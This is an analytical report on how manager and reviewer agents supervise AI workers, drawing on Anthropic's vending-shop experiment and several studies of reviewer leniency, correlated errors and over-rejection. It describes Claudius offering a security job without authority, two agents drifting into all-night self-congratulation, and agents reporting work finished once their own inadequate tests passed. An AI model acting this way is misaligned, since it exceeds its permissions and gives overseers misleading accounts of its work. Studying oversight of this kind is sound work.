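For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius a manager, a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash. Cash had a tool for setting objectives, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a shared Slack channel, and Cash decided whether to grant its requests to treat customers leniently. In one message, Cash wrote, "All financial decisions require CEO approval. No pricing under 50% margin."

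The same message reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000, but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. The error is small, but a spreadsheet would have avoided it, and tracking a sales target is one of a manager's simplest duties.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

Anthropic had introduced the manager, Cash, partly to reduce discounts and free items. After Cash took over, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items fell by half. However, the number of refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the business gives up the full price with each of these, rather than part of it as with a discount.

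Whether the shop gained from giving fewer discounts and more refunds depends on how many of each it gave before and how large the discounts were. Suppose every item sells for $20, and Claudius used to grant ten discounts of 10 per cent and one refund each week. The discounts and the refund each took $20, for a total of $40. With two discounts and three refunds, the total would rise to $64. But if Claudius had started with 40 discounts of 25 per cent and one refund, the same proportional changes would leave eight discounts and three refunds, and the weekly loss would fall from $220 to $100. Anthropic does not publish the starting numbers, but it concedes that the shop may have begun to make money in spite of Cash.

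The wording of Cash's rules may have encouraged the switch to refunds. A discount lowers the price and can break a rule about margins, while a refund leaves the price unchanged. Refunds may also have increased because the business grew. Anthropic opened shops in New York and London and added a second machine in San Francisco, and more sales usually lead to more refunds.

Cash approved roughly 89 per cent of Claudius's requests for leniency, refusing more than 100 and granting about eight times as many. A high approval rate is reasonable when an employee asks only for sensible things, but Claudius was known for giving too much away, and its manager was supposed to be stricter. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying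 model, so they were prone to correlated errors, in which one agent makes a mistake and the other fails to catch it.

### When the manager leaves the job too

Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night. The conversations began with business and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". In one message, Cash celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes in which the shop had supposedly gone from nothing to $527 and an infinite pipeline of sales. Claudius replied with more praise and a list of "ultimate completion metrics".

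This was goal drift by both agents, and the manager contributed to it. Each message prompted a reply, which gave the other agent something new to celebrate. At the invoicing firm, the equivalent would be a project-management agent that congratulates the software agent on its logging library and asks to hear more. After people noticed the overnight talk, Anthropic eventually stopped it with firmer prompts.

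People also had to intervene in ordinary business. One engineer asked the shop to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. It cancelled the plan when another staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

On another occasion, Claudius responded to a report of shoplifting by negotiating to hire a staff member as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone, it replied that the chief executive would have to approve the job anyway, although Claudius had already made the offer.

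Claudius could even be wrong about who its manager was. During a vote on what to name the new chief executive, staff persuaded Claudius to announce that one of them, Mihir, had been elected chief executive. The people running the experiment had to take the position back and give it to Cash. A firm can avoid this mistake by having the software identify the manager by its credentials, so that no one can become manager just by persuading the agent.

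### Procedures and a separate merchandise agent

Anthropic credits other changes with more of the improvement. One of the most useful was a procedure for new product requests. In the first phase, Claudius tended to reply at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, Anthropic prompted it to check both with its research tools before answering. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the prices and dates were more realistic.

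A procedure like this applies to every request at the point where the mistake would otherwise happen, so no second agent has to notice it. The invoicing firm could require its software agent to reproduce the faulty invoice and name the line that produces the extra penny before editing any code. The agent would then start in the tax module, though it could still get sidetracked later. A procedure is still only an instruction, and Anthropic gives no separate figures for its effect.

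The other successful change was adding Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other custom merchandise. Anthropic thinks it succeeded partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Clothius also had its own design tools and sold products that staff were keen to buy. It also made money on some tungsten cubes, which became easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine. The clear role may have helped, but popular products and better equipment would have helped too.

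### Why the manager's own effect is unknown

The shop's results improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on. But Anthropic changed much more than the management, and several other changes could have reduced discounts or raised profits without a manager.

| Change | Possible effect without a manager |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7 | Better judgement in general |
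| The inventory system always showed what each item had cost | Fewer sales at a loss |
| Claudius could create payment links | Payment before Claudius placed an order |
| Anthropic rewrote Claudius's prompts | Fewer unwise discounts and more realistic prices |
| Clothius took over merchandise | Profitable new products and a simpler job for Claudius |
| Staff grew tired of pressing for deals | Fewer requests for discounts |

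Anthropic says that better prompts and less persistent customers also helped curb the discounts, so it isn't clear how much of the 80 per cent fall Cash caused. The phases also had no sharp boundary, because Anthropic kept adjusting the system throughout.

To measure the manager's effect, Anthropic would have needed similar shops with and without a manager, running on the same model over the same period. It had shops in three cities, so it could have removed Cash from each in turn. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment has grown into AI-run stores and cafés, which may offer more opportunities for such a test.

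Anthropic also gave Wall Street Journal reporters access to Claudius, and they found creative ways to get free goods. Anthropic concludes only that a chief executive has to be well calibrated and that Cash was the wrong one for this business. None of this shows that a stricter manager would fail.

### An audit once the agent stops

A manager agent can also have a smaller job than Cash's. AgentGUI, a program for watching and steering several agents at once, includes a manager that audits an agent's work (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026). The manager breaks the task into criteria it can check, looks for evidence in the agent's transcript and files, judges each criterion, and writes a report. If the work is incomplete, the program restarts the agent and tells it to read the report.

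For the rounding ticket, the criteria might be that the three-line invoice shows £6.02 of tax and that the tests pass. The audit would find the first criterion unmet, even if the new logging library was good. But it would probably find this late, because the automatic audit runs only when an agent is idle and its task is unsolved, while the steering agent can write a note at any step.

Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on an invented patient's medical record of 98 files. A worker agent had to produce 15 documents, each combining information from the record. A scoring program checked whether all 15 existed. If any were missing, the manager audited the work once and the agent tried again. The manager ran on Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The workers ran on four smaller models from the same family, with 50 runs each.

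The first three columns of the table give the results, and the fourth gives the percentages as numbers of runs. The last column shows how many initially complete runs an audit could spoil before those losses cancelled its benefit.

| Worker's parameters | Complete before the audit | Complete after the audit | Incomplete runs rescued | Complete runs it could spoil before the gain disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
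| 0.8 billion | 10% | 26% | 8 of 45 | All of them |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% | 8 of 23 | 30% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% | 17 of 28 | 77% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% | 3 of 4 | 7% |

The manager could not raise false alarms in the experiment, because it audited only runs that the scoring program had already found incomplete. Outside a benchmark there is often no such program, so the manager would have to examine finished work too. Even an error-prone manager would probably still help the weaker workers, but the gain for the strongest worker would disappear if the manager sent back, and the worker then spoiled, more than about one in 15 complete runs.

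Zhao and colleagues also report no plain retry, in which the agent tries again without an audit, so some of the 36 rescued runs might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The biggest improvement came with the four-billion-parameter worker, which tended to save its documents under absolute file paths. The sandbox rejected those paths, so some documents never appeared in the workspace. The audit detected the missing documents and prompted the agent to write them again. The scoring program had already detected which documents were missing, so a message listing them might have worked just as well.

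The scoring program checked only that the documents existed, so a summary with the wrong dosage would count as complete. The manager was also at least three times the size of any worker, so the benefit may have come partly from a stronger model's advice. At the invoicing firm, the project-management agent would probably run on a model no stronger than the software agent's. In the experiment, the manager used less than 1 per cent of the tokens, although each token from a larger model costs more to produce.

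AgentGUI's audit is better evidence that a manager can detect unfinished work than that it can prevent drift. A worker that stops after 12 of 15 documents has done too little of the right kind of work, whereas the software agent with its logging library drifted, doing most of its work on the wrong problem.

### A manager that plans the whole project

Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, gave a manager agent a much larger job. Their simulator, MA-Gym, puts it in charge of an entire project with AI workers and simulated human workers. The manager can break tasks down, put them in order, assign them, inspect the results and send messages. It can also ask to end the project, but none of its 16 actions pauses an individual worker.

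They describe the state of a project at any moment as a tuple of five elements, *s* = ⟨*G*, *W*, *C*, *X*, *U*⟩:

- *G* is a graph of the tasks, with arrows showing which must come before which. At the invoicing firm, the rounding fix comes before the merge.
- *W* is the set of workers, with their skills, availability and costs.
- *C* contains the messages that the agents have exchanged.
- *X* contains everything the tasks have produced, such as the edited code.
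- *U* is a set of weights that records how much the client cares about cost, speed, quality and so on.

Whether the logging library is worth an hour depends largely on *U*. The manager can see *G*, the list of workers and the messages, but it may have to inspect a task to see *X* and ask the client about *U*. The client can also change *U* partway through the project. In many of the simulated projects, speed matters most at first, then quality, then compliance with rules. Each worker can also have its own aims, so a software agent in the model could value tidy logs more than the client does.

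Masters and colleagues tested three GPT-5 managers on 20 projects, including an airline's new route, a product recall and a contract negotiation. The first took a randomly chosen type of action at each step, with GPT-5 supplying the details. The second reasoned about the project and chose each action freely. The third assigned every task to a worker at the start and then did nothing more. The researchers ran each manager five times on each project, with a limit of 100 actions.

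Goal completion is scored from 0 to 1 based on 10 to 25 deliverables, and a language model judges whether each one is finished. Critical deliverables are worth up to 18 points, while supporting ones can be worth as few as 3. Each minor breach of the project's rules lowers the constraint score, and a serious breach reduces it to zero and ends the project.

| Manager | Goal completion | Keeping to constraints |
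|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Free choice of action | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigns everything at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that chose its actions freely did better than the random one but much worse than the one that assigned all the work at once and then stopped intervening. Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can do harm. Assigning everything at once helped most in projects with a lot to do, such as marketing campaigns and product launches. In work such as contract negotiation and university accreditation, the more active manager followed the rules better, scoring 0.579 against 0.419.

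Active management was also slow. Projects took an average of 46.9 simulated hours under the manager that could choose freely, and later tasks often had to wait for a simulated person to finish an earlier one. Assigning everything at the start was much quicker in 16 of the 20 projects, and saved 82.9 hours in the marketing campaign.

The team under the freely choosing manager completed 80 per cent of its tasks but earned less than a third of the points for deliverables. Either it finished many tasks worth little, or the results weren't good enough to count. A manager that tracks progress by counting completed tasks would miss both problems. The random manager's score is harder to explain, because by the same measure its team completed no tasks. The scoring may give some credit for unfinished work, or the two measures may cover different tasks.

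The manager seems to have done very little supervising. Over 100 runs, it took about 3,850 actions, or 39 per run. Three quarters of them assigned tasks, and most of the rest broke tasks down, reworded them or linked them together. It sent 213 messages and made 15 status checks in total. The harm that Masters and colleagues describe therefore came mainly from how the manager planned and distributed the work, and is weak evidence about the effect of watching a worker closely.

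GPT-4.1, in the same position, sent 509 messages and made 126 status checks. It did worse than GPT-5 at achieving the goals and about as well at keeping to constraints. More contact with the workers did not make up for weaker planning, although the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to test supervision.

No newer MA-Gym scores seem to have appeared by October 2026, and stronger models might manage these projects better. Even so, the invoicing firm gains little from a planning manager on a ticket with one task and one obvious worker. It might gain more on a release that needs work from several agents, a legal check and a person's signature, all in the right order.

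### A supervisor that may not choose the direction

Station, a simulated research community, has a supervisor with a much narrower job. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave Station's six agents a broad question, such as whether a game-playing neural network forms internal plans. The agents choose their own lines of research, run experiments and write papers for one another, with no score to measure their progress. Du and Chung worried that the agents would pursue easy questions and then justify them as important, much as the software agent does when it treats better logs as the key to the rounding error.

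One agent becomes the Supervisor after it has published a paper, so that it knows the work. From then on, the software prevents it from running experiments or publishing. Supervision then proceeds in these steps:

1. Each of the other agents submits a proposal that sets out its direction, explains why a human researcher would care about it, and commits the agent to it for at least 60 ticks. A tick is one round in which every agent acts once, and a run lasts 300.
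2. The Supervisor approves nearly every complete proposal that is relevant to the question.
3. Every ten ticks, or every 20 for long-standing agents, it holds a short meeting by mail. The agent reports what it has done and what it will do next, and the Supervisor checks that this fits the proposal.
4. An agent that wants to change direction early must make a formal request. The Supervisor refuses unless the work has become genuinely impossible, for instance because an essential software package is missing.
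5. After 60 ticks, the agent can extend its commitment or propose something new.

The Supervisor may not suggest research questions, recommend topics or offer changes to the code. It must keep each meeting to one or two rounds and state clearly when the meeting is over, so that nobody replies again. That rule could have helped Cash and Claudius. The Supervisor's power over the other agents is mostly verbal. Its instructions tell it to warn an agent that strays and order it to stop, but they do not mention any way to enforce the order.

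Du and Chung tested the Supervisor together with another new feature, Meta Reflection, which makes each agent review its own work every 50 ticks as an outside expert would. GPT-5.5 writes the review, whatever model the agent normally uses. With both features, the agents rediscovered 75.8 per cent of the 11 main findings of a published paper they had not been shown. Without them, the figure was 57.9 per cent, or about two findings fewer. The average project lasted 67.0 ticks with both features and 55.5 without.

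Du and Chung removed the two features together, so the Supervisor's separate effect is unknown. The comparison also covers only one research question, with three runs on each side. The Supervisor is more likely to have caused the longer projects than the extra findings, but it demands longer projects, so their length doesn't show that the research improved. The extra findings are better evidence of improvement. A language model counted them, and when checked, it agreed with one of the original paper's authors on 64 of 66 such judgements.

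The supervised team achieved this with one fewer researcher. The manager role goes to a GPT agent, and each run starts with only one, so the team gave up its only GPT researcher. But persistence over the full run may have mattered less than the design suggests. On this question, the agents had recovered 72.4 per cent of the findings by tick 100, when most had had time for at most one 60-tick commitment.

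Keeping agents to a direction also doesn't make the direction a good one. One of the original paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings and gave three quarters of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, because they focused on minor details. In Du and Chung's main example of an agent returning to the central question, Meta Reflection caused the change. The agent had been studying how the network processed walls and corridors. After the review, it applied the same method to the boxes that the network had to move, which were much more relevant to planning.

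Station's agents also recovered far more of the findings than two rival systems did. Averaged over three research questions, they recovered 62.7 per cent, compared with 15.4 per cent for a version of OpenAI's Codex in which a lead agent assigns research to the others. The systems also used different mixtures of models and different ways of working, so Du and Chung don't claim that a supervisor should leave the choice of direction to the workers.

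The invoicing firm has less reason to leave the choice to the software agent, because it already knows that it wants the rounding fixed. If the software agent could write its own proposal, it might commit itself to better logging, and this kind of supervisor would then keep it working on that, so the ticket would have to set the direction instead. The supervisor would also need more freedom to allow a change than the Station Supervisor, which has instructions to reject almost every request for one. If the penny error came from the shared number-formatting routine, for example, the software agent would have a good reason to leave the tax module.

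## How do supervising agents go wrong?

Suppose the project-management agent gets the software agent back to the tax module. The software agent changes the code to work out the tax on the invoice total, rounding it by adding half a penny and dropping everything smaller than a penny. The three-line invoice now shows £6.02. But the amounts on a credit note, which cancels an invoice, are negative. The same method turns −£6.018 into −£6.01, so the customer gets back a penny too little. The software agent's tests include no credit notes, so they all pass, and the agent reports the ticket as finished.

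The project-management agent has to approve this work or return it. It may overlook credit notes for the same reason the software agent did. It may also approve anything plausible, refuse anything it can't be sure of, or stop checking once it reads "all tests pass".

### Correlated errors

A second agent helps only where its mistakes differ from the first agent's. Suppose the software agent misses 20 per cent of the faults in its work, and a reviewer would also miss 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, the reviewer misses a fifth of what the software agent missed, so 4 per cent of faults get past both. If their errors are correlated, more get through. Rearranging the definition of error correlation in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives

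*P*(both miss) = *p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of faults that each agent misses and *ρ* is the correlation. With *p* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or three times as many faults as with independent errors.

| Correlation | Faults that both miss | Share of the software agent's missed faults that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
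| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, warned that supervising models can inherit the biases of the agents they watch and fail along with them, but they ran no experiments. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

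The 60 per cent figure shows why agreement between two models can be misleading, but it can't go into the formula above because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that erred picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

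Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA to separate shared mistakes from shared success. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance, so raw agreement says little. CAPA therefore compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

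CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. Across 130 models, the score rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. If that trend continues, supervision by a second model will help less as models improve.

Evidence from 2026 points the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. To show what this costs, Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

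effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this effective number above 1.8. Some of the correlation may come from wrong reference answers, which would make three good judges all seem to make the same error.

The obvious remedy is to use a reviewer from a different model family. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and that contained 150 planted errors. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64.

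However, GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Its review found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. In the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52 per cent of the errors and the mixed pair found 57 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Both missed 65, whereas independent reviewers with the same success rates would both have missed about 54, a correlation of roughly 0.3. The scoring may also have disadvantaged Claude, because it matched keywords against Korean text and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

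A different reviewer can also be a worse one. In the same trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, found only 20 to 24 per cent of the planted errors per review, compared with 27 per cent for Claude reviewing in a fresh session. By the formula, a similar, equally good reviewer with a correlation of 0.5 lets through 12 per cent of faults. A reviewer with fully independent errors does worse than the similar one only if it misses more than 60 per cent of faults, since 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

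Hossain and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in panels of AI judges. The errors of the strongest commercial models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small models that anyone can download. Adding five small models to a panel of six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3 per cent. The mixed panel was more accurate, by 71.3 to 68.0 per cent, on a second set of questions where the strong models were only slightly better than the small ones.

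Changing how the agents work on the problem can also make their errors differ. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models specify what a program should do in two very different formal languages. When both specifications were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 21.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25.2 per cent for two specifications in one language. On a second benchmark, the rates were 5.7 and 10.1 per cent. The invoicing firm could apply this by having the reviewer work out what tax each document should show before it reads the code.

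### Leniency

A lenient supervisor approves faulty work, as the chief executive agent in Anthropic's shop did when it granted most requests for generous treatment. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how lenient ten current models were when they reviewed code. The models judged 1,090 faulty implementations that a coding agent had submitted as finished and, for each request, a correct implementation by the same agent.

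Seven of the ten models (four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3) accepted between 77 and 95 per cent of the faulty implementations. Across all ten models, 53 per cent of the verdicts were right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The test was hard because the agents that wrote the code had already missed these faults, but a supervisor that reviews finished work faces the same kind of fault.

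Models also mark more leniently when the work comes from a model that resembles them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to similar models, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model got only 41 per cent right on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama got 51 per cent.

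This leniency may come from shared mistakes rather than favouritism, since a judge that makes the same mistake as the author will mark the answer correct whoever wrote it. To separate the two causes, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference. If most leniency comes from shared mistakes, hiding the author's name from the project-management agent will do little to reduce it.

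Written criteria are a common remedy for a judge's bias towards its own model family, with mixed results. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues in which judges showed this bias even when scoring against written criteria. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no such bias in four models that revised texts to meet instructions a program could check. This evidence is indirect, because revising a text is different from approving one, but it suggests that the kind of criterion matters. A judge applying the criterion "Handles credit notes correctly" has to decide what counts as correct, which it would not have to do if the criterion were "The credit note for the three-line invoice shows −£6.02".

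### Over-rejection

A firm could respond to leniency by telling its reviewer to be strict, but the reviewer may then reject good work. Shen and colleagues explain over-rejection as a form of goal drift. The team's goal is to finish the task, while the verifier's own goal is to accept only answers that are beyond doubt. A verifier that gives too much weight to its own goal keeps sending back answers that are already good enough, and the extra revisions can turn a success into a failure. At the invoicing firm, a reviewer might reject a correct fix because nobody has shown that it works in every currency. The software agent would then add currency code that wasn't part of the ticket, and might break the rounding again.

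In Cuadron and Gupta's trial, the three strict reviewers, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected between 41 and 58 per cent of the correct implementations, but they were not much better at recognising faults. The table shows what such reviewers would do to 100 tickets if the software agent got 80 right. The acceptance rates are invented but consistent with the trial.

| Reviewer | Correct work approved | Faulty work approved | Faulty share of approved work | Correct work returned |
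|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 20% | 0 |
| Lenient (accepts 95% of correct and 85% of faulty work) | 76 | 17 | 18% | 4 |
| Strict (accepts 50% of correct and 40% of faulty work) | 40 | 8 | 17% | 40 |

The strict reviewer returns ten times as much correct work as the lenient one, but approved work is almost as likely to be faulty.

A mistaken rejection may do little damage by itself. Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random, telling the agent only that verification had failed. In about 98 per cent of these cases, the work still passed after the unnecessary repair. But the rejections added up when agents worked through projects of 20 requests. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed projects by at most two percentage points, while rejecting one in two cancelled most of the benefit of having a check. A reviewer that gives a specific but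 wrong reason could do more harm, because the agent might act on it.

A reviewer from another model family raises false alarms of its own. Of the 1,995 false alarms that Song collected from the outside models, a keyword search attributed 187 to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. Blocking work only for serious findings would not solve the problem, because the outside models labelled 55 per cent of their false alarms and 70 per cent of their correct findings as major or critical.

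A better rule is to make the reviewer name the fault. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gave agents 265 code changes that contained a known security flaw, and repaired versions of the same changes. Grok 4.6 found 78.1 per cent of the flaws and GLM 5.3 found 74.7 per cent, and neither reported the original flaw in any repaired version. However, their total number of findings was only 4 and 6 per cent lower on the repaired code, so a firm that blocked every change with an open finding would probably block a lot of repaired code too.

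A justified rejection is also more useful when it names the fault. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents which test had failed, one round of repair achieved about as much as three rounds with rejections that gave no reason. If the project-management agent had to name a failing test whenever it returned work, it could no longer demand proof for every currency, though it might still write an incorrect test.

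### Judging the report in place of the work

A worker's summary is short and easy to read, but it leaves out every fault the worker doesn't know about. At the invoicing firm, "All tests pass" is true but doesn't cover credit notes. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often accept such reports from one another. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that a supervisor should judge an agent's work by signals recorded in outside systems instead of the agent's own account.

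Supervising agents may not examine work properly even when they have full access to it. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave reviewing agents a full copy of a software project and a change that had introduced a bug. The agents could run the code, but mostly read and searched it. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7 per cent of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9 per cent. Some agents believed a misleading description of the change or a misleading comment in the code.

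Even so, Claude Opus 5's five most important comments on each change identified 71.9 per cent of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had identified 47.7 per cent. Claude Opus 5 did much better than the near-random verdicts in Cuadron and Gupta's trial, but it had five chances to identify each bug, and the score doesn't penalise false alarms. It also did worse on bugs that human reviewers had missed, finding 64.2 per cent of those that people discovered only later, compared with 79.6 per cent of those they had caught before merging the change. On a large company's private code, agents scored up to 25.5 points lower, partly because more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the wider project.

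Getting one reviewer to search more thoroughly cost much less than adding reviewers. Yang and colleagues found that prompts encouraging exploration improved bug detection by up to 5.8 per cent and raised the cost by a tenth, while using several agents improved it by 4.7 per cent at more than five times the cost. In team debates, Pitre and colleagues found that the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions fell from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent when agents could look up evidence, but enlarging a team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

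A misleading summary is even less of a risk with ordinary tests than with a careful reviewer, because a program runs the tests and no summary can change the result. But tests miss faults in cases they don't cover. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, although those tests barely reduced the chance of a fault. The invoicing firm's software agent left credit notes out of its tests for the same reason that its code gets them wrong.

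Tests written by someone else worked better. Cuadron and Gupta built 280 series of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects and checked each submission with tests written by the projects' developers. Without feedback, the agents completed 51 per cent of the series on average. They completed 59 per cent when a failed test gave them the message "verification failed" and one chance to repair the work. However, the repairs also increased, by three to nine percentage points, the share of series in which a previously passing test broke.

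Few firms have a complete set of tests for every ticket. But someone who knows the invoicing firm's business could list the cases that matter, including a credit note, before the software agent starts. Checking the agent's work against that list would catch the penny error on credit notes, whichever models the agents run on.

### Teams with a faulty member

A supervisor that makes these mistakes is a faulty member of the team. In a 2024 experiment, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues introduced errors into the work of individual agents. Performance fell less in hierarchical teams than in teams arranged in a chain or as equals, but the experiment used models that are now old.

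Cuadron and Gupta provide newer evidence on what happens when an agent takes over faulty work. They used a series of requests, each in a fresh conversation, so the agent knew nothing about the earlier ones, much like a new colleague. GPT-6 Astra completed 93.9 per cent of requests when no earlier request was still failing, 89.4 per cent when one was, and 69.1 per cent when three or more were, partly because the later requests were harder. Agents rarely noticed the faults they had inherited, and without feedback only 14 to 33 per cent of failing tests were ever fixed. When an agent was told about a fault and repaired it, the next request went as well as if the fault had never existed.

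Discussion also gives a team a chance to recover from errors. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91 per cent of the debates that ended with a correct answer. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35 per cent, but failures to correct an error occurred in nearly all the failed debates and only 37 per cent of the successful ones. Teams running on a single model had more trouble recovering than teams that mixed models. Larger teams were more likely to suppress a correct answer held by a minority.

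The damage a faulty reviewer does depends on how the team reaches its decisions. Suppose three reviewers each catch 80 per cent of faults independently, and the majority decides. Together they catch 89.6 per cent. If one of them starts to approve everything, the team catches a fault only when both of the others do, which is 64 per cent of the time and worse than a single sound reviewer. If any reviewer can block the work, the one that approves everything can't override the other two, which together catch 96 per cent. But under that rule, a single reviewer that rejects everything stops all the work.

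A low average correlation between reviewers' errors doesn't rule out a faulty group among them. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of reviewers, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable. They tried ranking decisions by how much support came from reviewers outside the faulty group, which they sometimes identified using a small set of cases with known answers. On eight outside datasets, they let a program choose among this method, simple majority voting and two other rules, and it chose simple majority voting every time. Their method may therefore be useful only when a firm has good reason to think that some of its reviewers share a fault.

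## Can agents check one another without a manager?

Suppose the invoicing firm removes its project-management agent. The software agent writes a change, a testing agent and a reviewing agent examine it, and none of the three is in charge. The penny error on credit notes will still reach customers unless one of the agents is able to stop it and does so.

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) sets out mathematically when a peer can stop a harm. The experiments with real agents mostly test whether a peer that can stop one does.

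### Responsibility and k-oversight

Mohsen and Naumov draw a group decision as a set of points with arrows between them. At each point, one agent chooses which arrow to follow, and some of the end points are harmful. An agent's strategy is a fixed choice for every point that the agent controls. They then define two terms:

- An agent is *responsible* for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way there, it had a strategy that would have avoided harm whatever the other agents did.
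- A decision process has *k-oversight* if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome it can reach.

The first definition follows the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt criticised this principle in 1969. The definition does not depend on knowledge or effort, so an agent can be responsible for a harm it never noticed.

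### Six factories and three lakes

In Mohsen and Naumov's main example, six factories take turns dumping one load of pollutant each. Every factory can choose between two lakes.

| Factories | Lakes they can use |
|---|---|
| F1 and F4 | A or B |
| F2 and F5 | B or C |
| F3 and F6 | A or C |

Each lake therefore has four factories on its shore. The fish in a lake die only if all four use it, and it counts as harm if the fish die in any lake.

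If a single agent, Red, decides for all six factories, it can always spread the loads evenly. Red is then responsible whenever fish die, so the process has one-oversight. But nobody else can correct Red's mistakes.

Now suppose that Red decides for F1 and F4, Amber for F2 and F5, and Green for F3 and F6. F1 and F3 use Lake A, and F2 uses Lake C. Lake A already has two loads, and only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so Lake A is the only one that can still get four. That will happen only if Red's F4 and Green's F6 both use it. Either agent can save all the fish by choosing its other lake, so if the fish die, both are responsible. Amber could not have saved them because it has no factory on Lake A.

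Other choices by the first three factories lead to the same result. Either each lake has one load, so no lake can reach four, or one lake has two loads and two different agents control the remaining factories on its shore. The three agents therefore have two-oversight.

Two agents would have been enough, one deciding for the first three factories and the other for the last three. Each could guarantee the fish's survival by putting one load in each lake. Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of control gives *k*-oversight, a division among only *k* agents does too.

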